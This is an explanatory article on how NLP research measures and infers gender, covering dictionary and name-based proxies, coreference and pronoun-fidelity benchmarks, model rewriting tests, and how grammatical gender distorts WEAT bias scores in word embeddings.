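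Their program searches the first 20 words of each of a noun's first four definitions for five feminine words ("woman", "female", "wife", "daughter", "mother") and their masculine counterparts. It labels the noun feminine if it finds more feminine than masculine words, and neutral if the numbers are equal. It does this with three dictionaries and takes the majority label. A separate rule covers endings such as "-man" and "-woman", because WordNet (one of the dictionaries) defines "businessman" simply as a person.

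The program correctly labeled 87% of 134 words with a clear gender or a clearly neutral meaning, and 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia figure is the better guide to its accuracy, since Bartl and Leavy had used the 134 words to choose the program's settings. The 515 nouns were also a hard test, because they included only nouns that the program had labeled as gendered using at least one dictionary. Bartl and Leavy checked them by hand and judged 310 (60%) to be neutral.

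Some of the errors come from social gender in the dictionaries. The program labelled "nurse" and "soprano" feminine because their definitions mention women, although neither word excludes men. It labelled "crew" masculine because one definition in WordNet describes a rowing crew as a team of men. The program also labelled some gendered words neutral. The definition of "pope" doesn't mention men, presumably because readers know that popes are men, and the definition of "widow" contains both "woman" and "husband", which cancel out.

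Dictionaries are probably still a better source than the pronouns around a noun, which earlier programs used. Most nurses are women, so most texts call a nurse "she", and a program that relies on pronouns may classify "nurse" as a feminine word, treating a fact about employment as part of the word's meaning. If researchers used the program's list to decide which words to exclude from a test for stereotypes, the test would miss the stereotype that nurses are women.

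### Names

A first name usually reflects what parents believed about a baby's sex and the customs of their time and place. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) describes how much these customs vary. Nicola is usually a boy's name in Italy and a girl's name in Germany. Many Chinese names lose their link with gender when written in Latin letters, and names without a clear gender are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel. People also change their names, and in one study half of the gender-nonconforming people who had done so chose a neutral name.

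Programs that infer gender from names work worse outside the countries that supply most of their data. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared two popular tools and found they disagreed on 3.5% of English names but 13.2% of Persian ones.

Researchers have two common ways to deal with an unclear name, and both cause problems. One is to assign the more likely gender to everyone with that name. If 60% of people called Miaoran are women, the program labels everyone called Miaoran a woman and is wrong about 40% of them. The other is to leave unclear names out, which changes who is in the study. *The Effect of Gender Diversity on Scientific Team Impact* (2025) excluded authors with the 60 most common Chinese and Korean surnames because its tool for inferring gender works poorly on their first names, so its results may not hold for Chinese and Korean scientists. *Is Higher Team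 Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?* (2026) dropped 2,057 library science papers, about 9% of the total, because many of their authors gave only abbreviated names.

The only way to find out how often such labels are wrong is to ask people their gender. Lockhart and colleagues did this in 2023 with nearly 20,000 people who had published social science articles, most of them in the United States. As Gautam and colleagues report, the overall error rates of tools for inferring gender or race ranged from 4.6% to 86%. These rates don't carry over to other groups, such as users in India or American authors from an earlier century. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026) cites a 2023 evaluation in which tools misclassified women 3.5 times as often as men, and every tool misclassified all 139 non-binary people.

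Cao and Daumé III tested a name list that many NLP researchers have used. Bergsma and Lin built it in 2006 by matching names with the pronouns that refer to them in a large amount of text. When Cao and Daumé III looked up the 104 non-binary people in their test, the list gave "male" or "female" for 71% of those who go by "they", and the expected answer for only half of those who go by "she" or "he". The test was deliberately difficult, so it is weak evidence of the list's accuracy for people in general, but it shows that the errors fall heavily on non-binary people.

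Names are a better proxy for how others perceive someone's gender than for how that person identifies. A reader deciding which paper to cite may know only the author's name, so the gender it suggests can matter more than the author's identity. Gautam and colleagues criticise a 2020 study by Saif Mohammad for using names both to count how many NLP authors are women and to measure how often others cite them. The study of Persian used names that language models had made up, to see which stereotypes the models reproduce. It could not misgender anyone, because the names did not belong to real people.

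### Reasons for using two categories

Many researchers who use only two genders know that this leaves people out. One reason they give for doing it is comparison with earlier work. Dayanık and Padó wrote in 2021 that they assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and added that they did not mean to reject non-binary gender. Devinney and colleagues reply that assuming two genders rejects non-binary gender whatever the reason. They also object that if every new dataset has to match the old ones, nobody can change the categories.

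However, comparison with other data sometimes does justify using only two gender categories. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the gender that language models assume for people in 15 occupations with official US employment figures. Those figures count only women and men, so there is no figure to compare a third category with. Outside this comparison, the researchers could still report how often the models described someone as non-binary.

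Another reason is the lack of data. Chang and McKeown explained in 2019 that their method relied on "she" and "he" and could not easily include singular "they", and that their texts had too few examples of pronouns such as "ze". The study of computer science departments had survey answers from 811 people, of whom only 15 were non-binary, so any average for that group is very uncertain. Researchers can sometimes collect more data. In earlier work on news articles, Devinney and colleagues found that their category for people who were neither women nor men consisted mostly of mixed groups, so they added a second collection of texts with enough non-binary people to analyse.

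The best argument for rough proxies is that many studies need only averages for large groups. A few wrong labels may hardly change the average for thousands of women, even though each one misgenders somebody. The study of computer science departments supports this. Its method combined names with people's judgements of appearance and labelled 794 of the 811 people correctly, or 98%. The 17 people it mislabelled included all 15 non-binary scholars, so it was wrong about only two of the 796 others. The method therefore works very well for comparing women with men, but it can't be used to study non-binary people.

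### How errors change a measured difference

Most proxies are less accurate than that, and the effect of their errors depends on who gets the wrong label. Suppose a study compares citations for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and a program labels 90% of the 2,000 people correctly. In the first two rows of the table, women's papers actually average 20 citations and men's average 30. In the last row, both groups average 25.

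| Who gets the wrong label | True averages (women, men) | Measured averages (women, men) | Measured share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of women and 10% of men | 20, 30 | 21, 29 | 50% |
| 15% of women and 5% of men | 20, 30 | 20.6, 28.6 | 45% |
| women whose names the program doesn't know | 25, 25 | 27.5, 23.3 | 40% |

In the first row, the people labelled as women are 900 women and 100 men, who together average 21 citations. The same mixing lowers the men's average to 29, so a true gap of 10 shrinks to 8. In general, if a is the share of people labelled as women who really are women, and b is the share of people labelled as men who really are men, then

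measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap

This holds only if the people with wrong labels have the same average as the rest of their gender. Here a and b are both 0.9, so the study finds 80% of the true gap. In the second row the gap shrinks by about as much, but the study also undercounts women.

In the last row, the program's list lacks the names of 20% of the women and 20% of the men, perhaps because they come from countries the list covers poorly, and the program labels all these people as men. Suppose they average 15 citations and everyone else averages 27.5. The program then moves 200 women with few citations into the men's group, so women appear to average 4.2 more citations than men, although the true averages are equal.

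The argument from averages is therefore sound when errors are few or unrelated to what the study measures. Random errors make a real gap look smaller, so a study that still finds one has probably underestimated it, and researchers who know a and b can correct the figure. An overall accuracy of 90% isn't enough to show that the argument holds, since it is the same in all three rows. Researchers also need to know whose names the program gets wrong, which means asking at least some of the people in their own sample.

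### What critics recommend

The recommendation with the least controversial basis is that authors should say which kind of gender they mean and check that their method measures it. Devinney and colleagues build on Brian Larson's 2017 guidelines. Larson advised researchers to state their theory of gender, avoid using gender as a variable unless they need it, explain how they assign people to categories, and respect the people concerned, above all by relying on those people's own descriptions of themselves where possible.

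*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) defines gender as the category that a language model assigns to an imaginary writer. It classifies the models' answers as girl, boy or non-binary and makes no claims about anyone's sex. This makes it clear that the study is about social gender, as reflected in the models' answers.

Gautam and colleagues go further. They argue that nobody should take a name-based analysis seriously unless it includes a comparison with people's self-reports, and that research can include everyone only if it stops inferring individuals' gender from names. The first demand rests on evidence about errors. The second also depends on how one weighs the people whom the labels misgender against what a study of, say, women's share of publications might achieve.

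Cao and Daumé III openly take the normative position that systems built on the folk view of gender can seriously harm transgender people and that researchers should try to reduce this harm. Someone who disagreed could still accept their count of papers. They would also still have a reason to care about the confusion between language and social gender, because a program that treats "nurse" as meaning a woman misinterprets the English word on any theory of gender.

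*Some Myths About Bias* (Calado, 2025) draws on queer studies, which examines how categories of gender and sexuality work. It criticizes a habit of thinking in opposites that extends beyond how many genders are counted. Much of the critique concerns the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as words for women and for men, lie to two other sets. Calado objects that a single bias score can't distinguish a stereotype from an insult or from a group's absence from the data. Calado also objects to treating words for women and men as mirror images, as if making them equally close to every other word would make a program fair.

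Calado analyses other people's methods and reports no new measurements, but parts of the analysis can be tested. Researchers can check whether "spinster" and "bachelor" differ in tone or in how often people use them. If they do, swapping one for the other changes more than gender. Calado's view that a stereotype can be harmless, such as the link between women and the word "delicate", is a value judgement that no embedding can confirm. Calado does not want to abandon binaries and sees promise in setting one stereotype against another, for example by adding phrases such as "the pretty doctor" to training data so that a stereotype about looks counteracts one about jobs.

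## How English systems infer a person's gender from words

Programs that process English infer gender from names and pronouns, much as researchers do when they use these as proxies. In coreference resolution, for example, a program must decide whom "her" refers to in "John and Mary visited her mother". Most readers take it to mean Mary. Cao and Daumé III describe the reasoning as a rough chain of three steps, each of which can go wrong.

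| Step | In the example | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| infer a gender from each name | John is a man, Mary is a woman | John is a woman, or the reader doesn't know the name |
| infer a gender from the pronoun | "her" refers to a woman | "her" refers to a non-binary person who goes by "she" |
| look for a match | Mary fits and John doesn't | both names fit, or the text misgenders someone |

A program can also get the right answer from a wrong inference. It may infer that Mary is a woman and conclude that "her" refers to Mary. If Mary is a non-binary person who goes by "she", that conclusion is correct even though Mary isn't a woman.

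Names indicate gender only to readers who know them. Someone unfamiliar with Chinese and Indian names would find it hard to tell whom "her" refers to in "Liang and Aditya visited her mother." In "My brother and niece visited her mother," the lexical gender of "brother" and "niece" provides the clue. Readers are probably least sure about "The nurse and the actor visited her mother," which offers little except stereotypes about jobs.

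### Three tests from 2018

In 2018, three teams published tests of gender bias in coreference programs. One test, Winogender, by Rachel Rudinger and colleagues, uses short sentences about someone with an occupation and one other person. Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, gives an example from WinoPron, a corrected version of Winogender. A janitor warns a child not to step on a wet floor, so that "his work" isn't undone. The work is the janitor's whether the pronoun is "his", "her" or "their". Winogender changes the pronoun, and so the referential gender, to measure social gender. If a program links "his" to the janitor but not "her", it has relied on a stereotype about janitors.

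WinoBias, by Jieyu Zhao and colleagues, uses very similar sentences with "he" and "she". It compares sentences in which grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to with sentences in which it doesn't, and it also swaps the genders.

For GAP, Kellie Webster and colleagues took passages from Wikipedia that contain a pronoun and two names of the same gender. They held gender constant to test how well programs work when gender can't help them. Cao and Daumé III point out that Webster and colleagues never explain what they mean by "gender" or how they decided that two people had the same one. Webster and colleagues could have meant the people's own identities, the pronouns in the article or the gender that readers associate with the names.

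People interpreted the Winogender sentences reliably, but programs mostly failed, and their errors typically matched stereotypes. The programs did better with "he" than with "she" and could not interpret "they". They also performed poorly on GAP, which suggests that some of their success on other tests came from gender cues.

### What the instructions to annotators contain

Coreference programs learn from texts in which people have marked which words refer to the same person. Cao and Daumé III examined 13 English datasets of this kind and found that the annotation guides for seven of them contain examples with personal pronouns. These examples use "he" 37 times, "she" 9 times and "they" 7 times. Six of the uses of "they" refer to an unspecified person or each member of a group, and one refers to several people. None refers to a particular person, and no guide has an example with a neopronoun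 such as "xe".

These numbers are small, and annotators could still have marked a singular "they" correctly without an example. The lack of neopronouns in the texts probably matters more. Cao and Daumé III searched all 13 datasets for several neopronouns and found only one "hir", almost certainly a misprint for "his". A program trained on such texts cannot learn from them that "hir" is a pronoun. The software they used to split text into words also often failed to split "xey're" in two, although it splits "they're".

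### Hiding one cue at a time

To find out which cues people use, Cao and Daumé III built a dataset called MAP (Maybe Ambiguous Pronoun). Like GAP, it consists of Wikipedia passages with two names and a "he" or "she", but the two names may differ in gender. People choose the name that the pronoun refers to. Cao and Daumé III then hid up to four kinds of cue. The table shows how they changed a passage about Rebekah Johnson Bobbitt, a sister of US president Lyndon B. Johnson.

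| Cue | Original | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| pronoun | she | they (in other passages "xey" or "ze") |
| name | Lyndon B. Johnson | T. Schneider |
| noun with lexical gender | sister | sibling |
| term of address | Mrs. | nothing |

The test had ten versions. One was the original text, and four each hid one kind of cue. Another hid all four kinds, one restored only the pronouns, and the last three each restored the pronouns and one other kind of cue. Online workers from five English-speaking countries chose a name and rated how sure they were.

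Accuracy fell significantly when "he" and "she" were missing, and names were the next most important cue. Hiding nouns such as "sister" or titles such as "Mrs." made no significant difference, but only 49% of the passages contained such a noun and 3% a title, so the test could easily have missed an effect. Without the original pronouns, accuracy was about the same whether or not the other cues were visible. This makes sense, because knowing that Bobbitt is a sister doesn't help a reader find the referent of "they". Workers were less sure of their answers in the versions where they made more mistakes.

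Five coreference programs showed much the same pattern, with lower accuracy throughout. Their scores dropped sharply without gendered pronouns, and one of them, an older Stanford program with hand-written rules, also did much worse without names.

Cao and Daumé III argue that if only "he" and "she" are restored and all other cues stay hidden, any change in the answers must come from social gender. In the Bobbitt passage, for example, readers may conclude that "she" isn't T. Schneider because they read that Schneider was the 36th president.

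That comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of gender, because replacing "she" changes more than gender. "They" can be plural, and many readers have rarely seen "xey", so some of the lost accuracy may be due to ambiguity or unfamiliarity. Hiding names has a similar problem, because a reader who sees "Lyndon B. Johnson" may know that Johnson was a man without inferring it from "Lyndon". Cao and Daumé III did ask workers whether they recognised anyone in the passage.

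They also acknowledge that a writer who couldn't rely on names to make "her" clear would probably have written something like "Modi's mother" instead, so they treat the measured effects as an upper limit. MAP shows that gender cues help people and programs find the right answer in ordinary text, but it doesn't measure how often the same cues lead to a wrong one.

### Texts by and about trans people

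Cao and Daumé III collected GICoref, a set of 95 texts in which the usual assumptions about gender often fail. The texts are Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals, and fan fiction. Some of the people in them change their name or pronouns partway through, and some are misgendered. According to their earlier conference paper, 27% of the pronouns are "he", 20% are "she", 35% are "they" and 18% are neopronouns.

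The table gives the results for the same five programs. Precision is roughly the share of correct links among those a program makes between expressions, recall is the share of all correct links that it finds, and F1 combines the two. The last three columns show how many of the pronouns each program recognised as referring to something, whether or not it linked them to the right person.

| Program | Precision | Recall | F1 | Found "he" and "she" | Found "they" | Found neopronouns |
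|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 | 40.4% | 29.2% | 33.9% | 96.4% | 93.0% | 25.4% |
| Hugging Face | 68.8% | 22.3% | 33.6% | 95.4% | 85.0% | 21.1% |
| Stanford, rules | 50.8% | 23.9% | 32.5% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 0.0% |
| Stanford, statistical | 59.8% | 24.1% | 34.3% | 96.2% | 86.8% | 20.4% |
| Stanford, neural | 59.4% | 24.0% | 34.2% | 96.6% | 90.1% | 0.0% |

The Stanford neural program scores about 60% on CoNLL-2012, a standard test, so 34% is very low. But fan fiction may be hard for reasons unrelated to gender, and GICoref has no comparison set of similar texts about other people. The last three columns are better evidence about gender because they compare pronouns within the same texts. The programs found nearly every "he" and "she" but missed most of the neopronouns, and two programs missed all of them.

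One text describes the artist Emma Sulkowicz carrying a mattress around campus as an artwork and mentions that Sulkowicz uses the pronoun "they". The Hugging Face program wrongly linked "they" to the artwork.

Misgendering hardly affects the scores. Only 0.6% of the references to people in GICoref misgender them or use a former name. Whether these count as correct or incorrect changes each score by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a program could repeat all of them with almost no effect on its score.

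### From finding the person to choosing the pronoun

Language models also have to choose pronouns for the people they write about, which is the reverse of coreference resolution. In 2023, Tamanna Hossain and colleagues published a test of this, MISGENDERED. Each item gives a person's pronouns, for instance "Aamari's pronouns are xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself", and then a sentence about that person with a pronoun missing. On average, the models tested filled in the right pronoun 75.9% of the time for "he" and "she", 31.0% for "they" and 7.6% for neopronouns such as "xe".

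In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with five newer models in July 2025. The last column shows the average for eight neopronouns.

| Model | "he" | "she" | "they" | Neopronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 73.9% |
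| Qwen-Turbo (Alibaba) | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 30.7% |

The gap between pronouns has closed in the two best models, which do at least as well with neopronouns as with "he". Comparing them with the 2023 average overstates the improvement, since the best model of that year, ChatGPT, already got about 75% of neopronouns right. The companies have released stronger models since July 2025, so current models can probably score higher.

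DeepSeek-V3's low scores probably have little to do with gender, because it did badly even with "he". When Tang and colleagues gave it a few solved examples first, its scores rose to 77.9% for "he" and 99.7% for "they". Without the examples, it had probably failed to identify what kind of answer was required.

Other tests are less encouraging, at least for older and smaller models. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), nearly all the models tended to replace neopronouns with "he" or "she", especially GPT-2, Llama 2 and 3, Mistral and Gemma. Results also depend on whether researchers compare the probabilities a model gives to different pronouns or let it write and check the text. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) applied both methods to three datasets and six models, and the methods gave conflicting results in 20.2% of cases. A manual check of 2,400 texts also found misgendering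 that went far beyond pronouns and that automatic tests aren't designed to detect.

### A second person in the text

Each MISGENDERED question includes the answer and mentions nobody else whose pronoun a model could use by mistake. Gautam, Bingert and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs*, made the task more realistic with a dataset called RUFF. One item introduces an accountant with "her stomach was full" and later leaves a blank, where the answer is "her", in a sentence about the accountant's charges. Harder versions add up to five sentences in between about someone else, such as a taxpayer who goes by "they". Gautam and colleagues call the ability to keep using the right pronoun "pronoun fidelity".

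Adding one sentence about another person lowered the models' accuracy by 34 percentage points on average. Two people who tried 600 items got 99.8% right. With five such sentences, Llama-2-70B chose the right pronoun only 37% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four pronouns. MosaicBERT, a far smaller model that reads text in both directions, reached 87%. Most current chatbots, like Llama, read text from left to right.

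Gautam and colleagues sorted the errors by cause. A model could repeat the other person's pronoun, or use the one it would have chosen for an accountant without any context, which was most often "he". Where they could tell the two causes apart, these explained 74% to 93% of errors. For most models, repetition was the more common cause. A wrong "he" is therefore not always evidence of a stereotype about accountants, since the model may have repeated the last pronoun in the text.

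Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, looked for these causes inside ten open models. They copied parts of a model's internal state from one sentence into another and observed how its choice of pronoun changed. They then tried to predict the choice by giving each pronoun a a score:

score(a) = w₁·[a = stated] + w₂·[a = latest] + w₃·[a = stereotype]

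Each bracket is 1 if the pronoun a is the one stated for the person, the latest one in the text or the one stereotypical for the occupation, and 0 otherwise. The weights w show how much each factor matters, and the last two weights can differ between pronouns. The predictions matched the models' real probabilities with scores of 0.915 to 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match.

The pronoun stated for the person should matter most, but it contributed little. The formula for Qwen2.5-7B still had a match of 0.915 without the stated pronoun, but only 0.700 without the other two factors. The difference was much smaller in the other nine models, where the stated pronoun alone gave a match of at least 0.86. Trinley and colleagues also found that a model's internal representations of the stated pronoun and the stereotype overlap. The evidence that models rely on repetition and stereotypes is therefore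 fairly strong for one model and suggestive for the rest.

Training in step-by-step reasoning somewhat improves how models handle pronouns. Gautam compared six open models with versions trained on another model's worked solutions, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. Accuracy on six pronoun tests, including GAP, WinoPron and RUFF, rose by a relative 31%, but most models still did only slightly better than chance on the tests where chance could be calculated. Part of the gain came from following instructions better. The one model already trained to follow instructions improved less on the coreference tests and got worse on MISGENDERED.

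Open models of up to about 70 billion parameters still show the old failures when a text mentions two people. These models are much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, so the results may not hold for those.

### Rewriting longer texts

People often ask language models to summarise or rewrite a text, and the model can add a gender that wasn't there. *ProText* (Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misgendering, which is changing a gender that the text gives, for example from "she" to "he", from gendering, which is adding one where the text gives none.

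ProText contains 640 short English texts, such as emails and messages, written by 100 native speakers. Each text is about a person identified by a name, job, title or family relationship, and refers to that person with "he", "she", "they" or no pronoun. In April 2025, Kotek and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite the texts as journalism and to make them funnier. Another language model identified the pronouns in the rewritten texts, and people checked its output.

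The models misgendered people less than 5% of the time when the text used "he" or "she". When it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, which matched the stereotype if there was one and otherwise tended to be male. For example, Gemini described a social worker of unstated gender as a "nice lady". GPT-4o described someone who had been hunting as a man, and Eli Thompson, who was cooking for a husband, as a woman.

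Models assigned gender most often with titles and family words, where doing so is easiest to justify. "Husband" and "Mrs." have lexical gender, so a model that continues with "he" or "she" may be following the word's meaning rather than a stereotype. The meaning of "social worker" gives no such basis for calling the person a lady. A single rate of gendering combines both kinds of inference, so the figures for jobs are better evidence of stereotyping.

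ProText also leaves out combinations such as "mom" with "he", has no neopronouns and usually describes only one main person. It tests two models that are no longer current, with two instructions. The results show that models can gender people often even when they rarely misgender them. A test like MISGENDERED would miss this because it always states the person's pronouns.

### Predicting a referent and asserting a gender

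Human readers also infer gender from names, so a program that does the same may simply be predicting well. Cao and Daumé III accept much of this argument. In "Tom and Mary went to his house", a writer can reasonably expect readers to take "his" to mean Tom's, and a program meant to work out what writers mean needs to account for that. Cao and Daumé III ask developers to consider the risks of using such cues but don't demand that they remove them.

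A little arithmetic shows how far the objection goes. Suppose that in "John and Mary visited her mother" both people are equally likely to be the one meant before the reader gets to the pronoun. If m is the probability that a writer would use "her" for Mary, and j the probability for John, then

p(Mary | "her") = m / (m + j)

With m at 99% and j at 1%, Mary is the right choice 99% of the time. But if the text already establishes that John goes by "she", j also rises to about 99%, and the probability that Mary is the right choice falls to 50%. A program that still chooses Mary with confidence is no longer predicting well, because it does not use this information.

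The programs that Cao and Daumé III tested made even clearer mistakes. Given "Tom regards herself in the mirror" after a sentence about Tom and Mary, two of the programs linked "herself" to Mary, although English grammar allows only Tom. Such a program can still have high average accuracy, since few texts call Tom "she", but its errors will fall mostly on the small group of people whose pronouns are unusual for their names.

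A good prediction about whom a word refers to doesn't justify stating that person's gender. A coreference program has to link "her" to someone, but it can choose Mary as the more likely person without recording that Mary is a woman. A model that rewrites a message about a social worker can avoid choosing a gender by repeating "the social worker" or using "they". If it writes "lady", it presents a guess about the person's gender as fact.

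Some tests of language models also blur this distinction. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues gave models sentences such as "Alex was very emotional. Xe cried loudly and often" and asked for the person's most likely gender identity. The only options were male, female and non-binary, and the pronoun determined which one counted as correct. GPT-4o got 99.2% right. But people who go by "she" or "he" can be non-binary, so it would have been more accurate to answer that the person's gender identity can't be determined from the sentence, though that answer would have lowered a model's score.

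Claude 4 Sonnet gave the expected answer for only 41.7% of the sentences that combined a woman's name with "he". It may have inferred the person's gender from the name, which would repeat the old mistake of the coreference programs. Or it may have inferred from the mismatch that the person was non-binary, a guess about identity that the test counts as wrong.

Avoiding gender also causes problems. In ProText, Gemini sometimes replaced "he" with "they", for example in texts about a florist and a hairdresser. This removes the gender the writer had stated, and some people who go by "he" or "she" experience "they" as misgendering. Kotek and colleagues found such replacements only where the person's gender went against the job's stereotype or the job had no gender stereotype, so the change removed mentions of men in jobs that people associate with women.

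## How agreement distorts bias tests on word embeddings

Researchers who apply a bias test designed for English to a language with grammatical gender, such as Spanish, can mistake grammar for a stereotype.

A program learns a word's embedding from the words that occur nearby, including articles and adjectives that agree with it in gender. In Spanish, "mujer" (woman) and "mesa" (table) both often follow the article "la" and take feminine adjectives such as "alta" (tall or high). The program therefore gives the two nouns more similar vectors than their meanings justify, even if nobody associates tables with women. The same happens with "hombre" (man) and "árbol" (tree), which both occur with "el" and "alto".

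*How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* gives an example from Italian, where "gita" (trip) is feminine and "viaggio" (journey) is masculine (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019). In English embeddings, "journey" is one of the ten words closest to "trip". In Italian, most of the ten words closest to "gita" are feminine, and "viaggio" isn't one of them.

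Gonen and colleagues measured the effect on 529 pairs of nouns for things. They compared the cosine similarity of pairs whose nouns share a gender with that of pairs whose nouns don't. They also measured the similarity of the pairs' English translations. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

| Nouns | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
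|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English translations of the Italian pairs | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English translations of the German pairs | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

The English rows show how much of the gap comes from meaning, since English has no gender agreement. Meaning accounts for very little of the gap in Italian but more than half in German, probably because German nouns that share a gender are also somewhat more alike in meaning.

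Spelling can strengthen the effect in programs such as fastText, which build a word's vector partly from pieces of the word. Nouns with the same feminine ending therefore also share part of their vectors.

### The WEAT score

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People who associate men with science, for example, are faster when "men" and "science" share a key than when "women" and "science" do.

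WEAT replaces reaction times with cosine similarities. The first step is to score a single word w:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

Here A and B are two sets of words, such as words for women and words for men, and cos(w, a) is the cosine similarity of the vectors for w and a. With these sets, a positive score means that w is closer to the words for women.

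The second step compares two lists of words, X and Y, such as words for the arts and words for science:

d = [ mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y ] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over all words in X and Y

The result d is the effect size, which in this example is positive if the arts words are closer to women than the science words are. Researchers usually call an effect of 0.8 or more large. If the two lists are equally long, d cannot exceed 2, because the standard deviation is always at least half the difference between the two means. To test whether chance could explain a result, researchers divide the same words between X and Y in other ways and count how often the difference is larger.

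### A noun with the wrong sign

To see how agreement affects the score, suppose that each word vector has two coordinates and a length of 1. The first reflects agreement and is positive for words that occur with feminine forms. The second reflects social association and is positive for words that people link with women.

| Word | Agreement | Social association |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.8 | 0.6 |
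| man | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| a feminine noun that people link with men | 0.8 | −0.6 |

For vectors of length 1, the cosine is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

cos(noun, woman) = 0.8 × 0.8 + (−0.6) × 0.6 = 0.28

cos(noun, man) = 0.8 × (−0.8) + (−0.6) × (−0.6) = −0.28

s = 0.28 − (−0.28) = +0.56

The feminine noun scores +0.56 towards women, although people associate it with men, because agreement adds 1.28 to the score and social association subtracts only 0.72. A masculine noun with the same social association would score −2.00.

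Grammatical gender seems to distort the result for Spanish "fuerza" (strength), a feminine noun for a trait people associate with men. *Measuring Gender Bias in Word Embeddings of Gendered Languages* (Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan, 2022) reports an effect size of 1.0 towards women for the word, using a single-word version of WEAT.

In a full test, the errors of individual nouns may or may not cancel out. Suppose people link every arts noun with women (a social coordinate of 0.6) and every science noun with men (−0.6). The table shows the effect size for different mixtures of feminine and masculine nouns. In the first row, the agreement coordinate of every arts and science noun is zero, and the rest of each vector's length is unrelated to gender.

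| Nouns in the lists | Mean score, arts | Mean score, science | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| no agreement | +0.72 | −0.72 | 2.00 |
| both lists half feminine | +0.72 | −0.72 | 0.98 |
| science all feminine, arts half feminine | +0.72 | +0.56 | 0.18 |
| science all feminine, arts all masculine | −0.56 | +0.56 | −2.00 |

The stereotype is equally strong in every row, but the effect size ranges from the highest possible value to the lowest. Even with perfectly balanced lists, the effect size falls by half. The difference between the means stays correct, but agreement still spreads the scores within each list, which increases the standard deviation. A researcher who compared a language like the one in the second row with English could wrongly conclude that its speakers have weaker stereotypes.

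### The first demonstration

McCurdy and Serbetçi were the first to demonstrate the problem, in *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020), which they had presented at a workshop in 2017. They used film and television subtitles in English, Dutch, German and Spanish that were translations of one another, so differences between the languages could not come from subject matter. Each language had 5,700 documents and between 2.6 and 2.9 million words.

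They prepared two versions of the text in each language, one unchanged and one lemmatized to remove gender endings, and trained ten embeddings on each. Training is partly random, so an average over ten embeddings is more reliable than a single result.

The first test, on the unchanged text, was whether career words are closer to words for men, and family words to words for women. The effect size was 1.6 in English and 1.0 in Dutch, both statistically significant. In German it was 0.85 but not quite significant, with an 8% probability that chance alone would produce a larger difference. In Spanish that probability was over 30%.

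They then tested whether masculine nouns for objects are closer to words for men, and feminine ones to words for women. The effect size was 1.9 in both German and Spanish, close to the maximum of 2. The nouns had opposite genders in the two languages, as in the bridge experiment, so their meanings can't explain why the association followed grammatical gender in both.

The result also holds for embeddings trained on far more text than the subtitles. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used fastText embeddings trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages. They compared nouns that are similar in meaning but opposite in grammatical gender, such as the Italian words for "molecule" (feminine) and "atom" (masculine). The effect size was 1.55 in German and between 1.79 and 1.85 in French, Italian, Spanish and Polish.

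Grammatical gender doesn't always cause this problem. Dutch nouns have two genders, common and neuter, and the words for "man" and "woman" are both common, so they take the same article, "de". Agreement therefore doesn't separate words for women from words for men, which is why McCurdy and Serbetçi group Dutch with English.

### Career and family within one gender

If agreement merely hid the career stereotype in German and Spanish, the stereotype should reappear when all the nouns have the same gender. McCurdy and Serbetçi tested this with five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. The table gives the difference between career and family words before dividing by the standard deviation. A positive number fits the stereotype.

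| Nouns compared | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| masculine only | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| feminine only | 0.80 | 0.19 |

The stereotype appeared among feminine nouns but not among masculine ones. The German result for feminine nouns was reliable, with an effect size of 1.1. In the invented example, agreement adds the same amount to the score of every feminine noun, so topics would differ by the same amount within each gender. Real embeddings seem less simple, but with only five nouns in each group, one or two unusual words could also have produced this pattern. It is therefore much weaker evidence than the result for objects.

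### Why Polish seemed to link women with science

*ValNorm Quantifies Semantics to Reveal Consistent Valence Biases Across Languages* (Toney-Wails and Caliskan, 2020) applied a WEAT for gender and science to seven languages. In Polish, the science words were closer to words for women than the arts words were, the opposite of what psychologists find when they test people in Poland.

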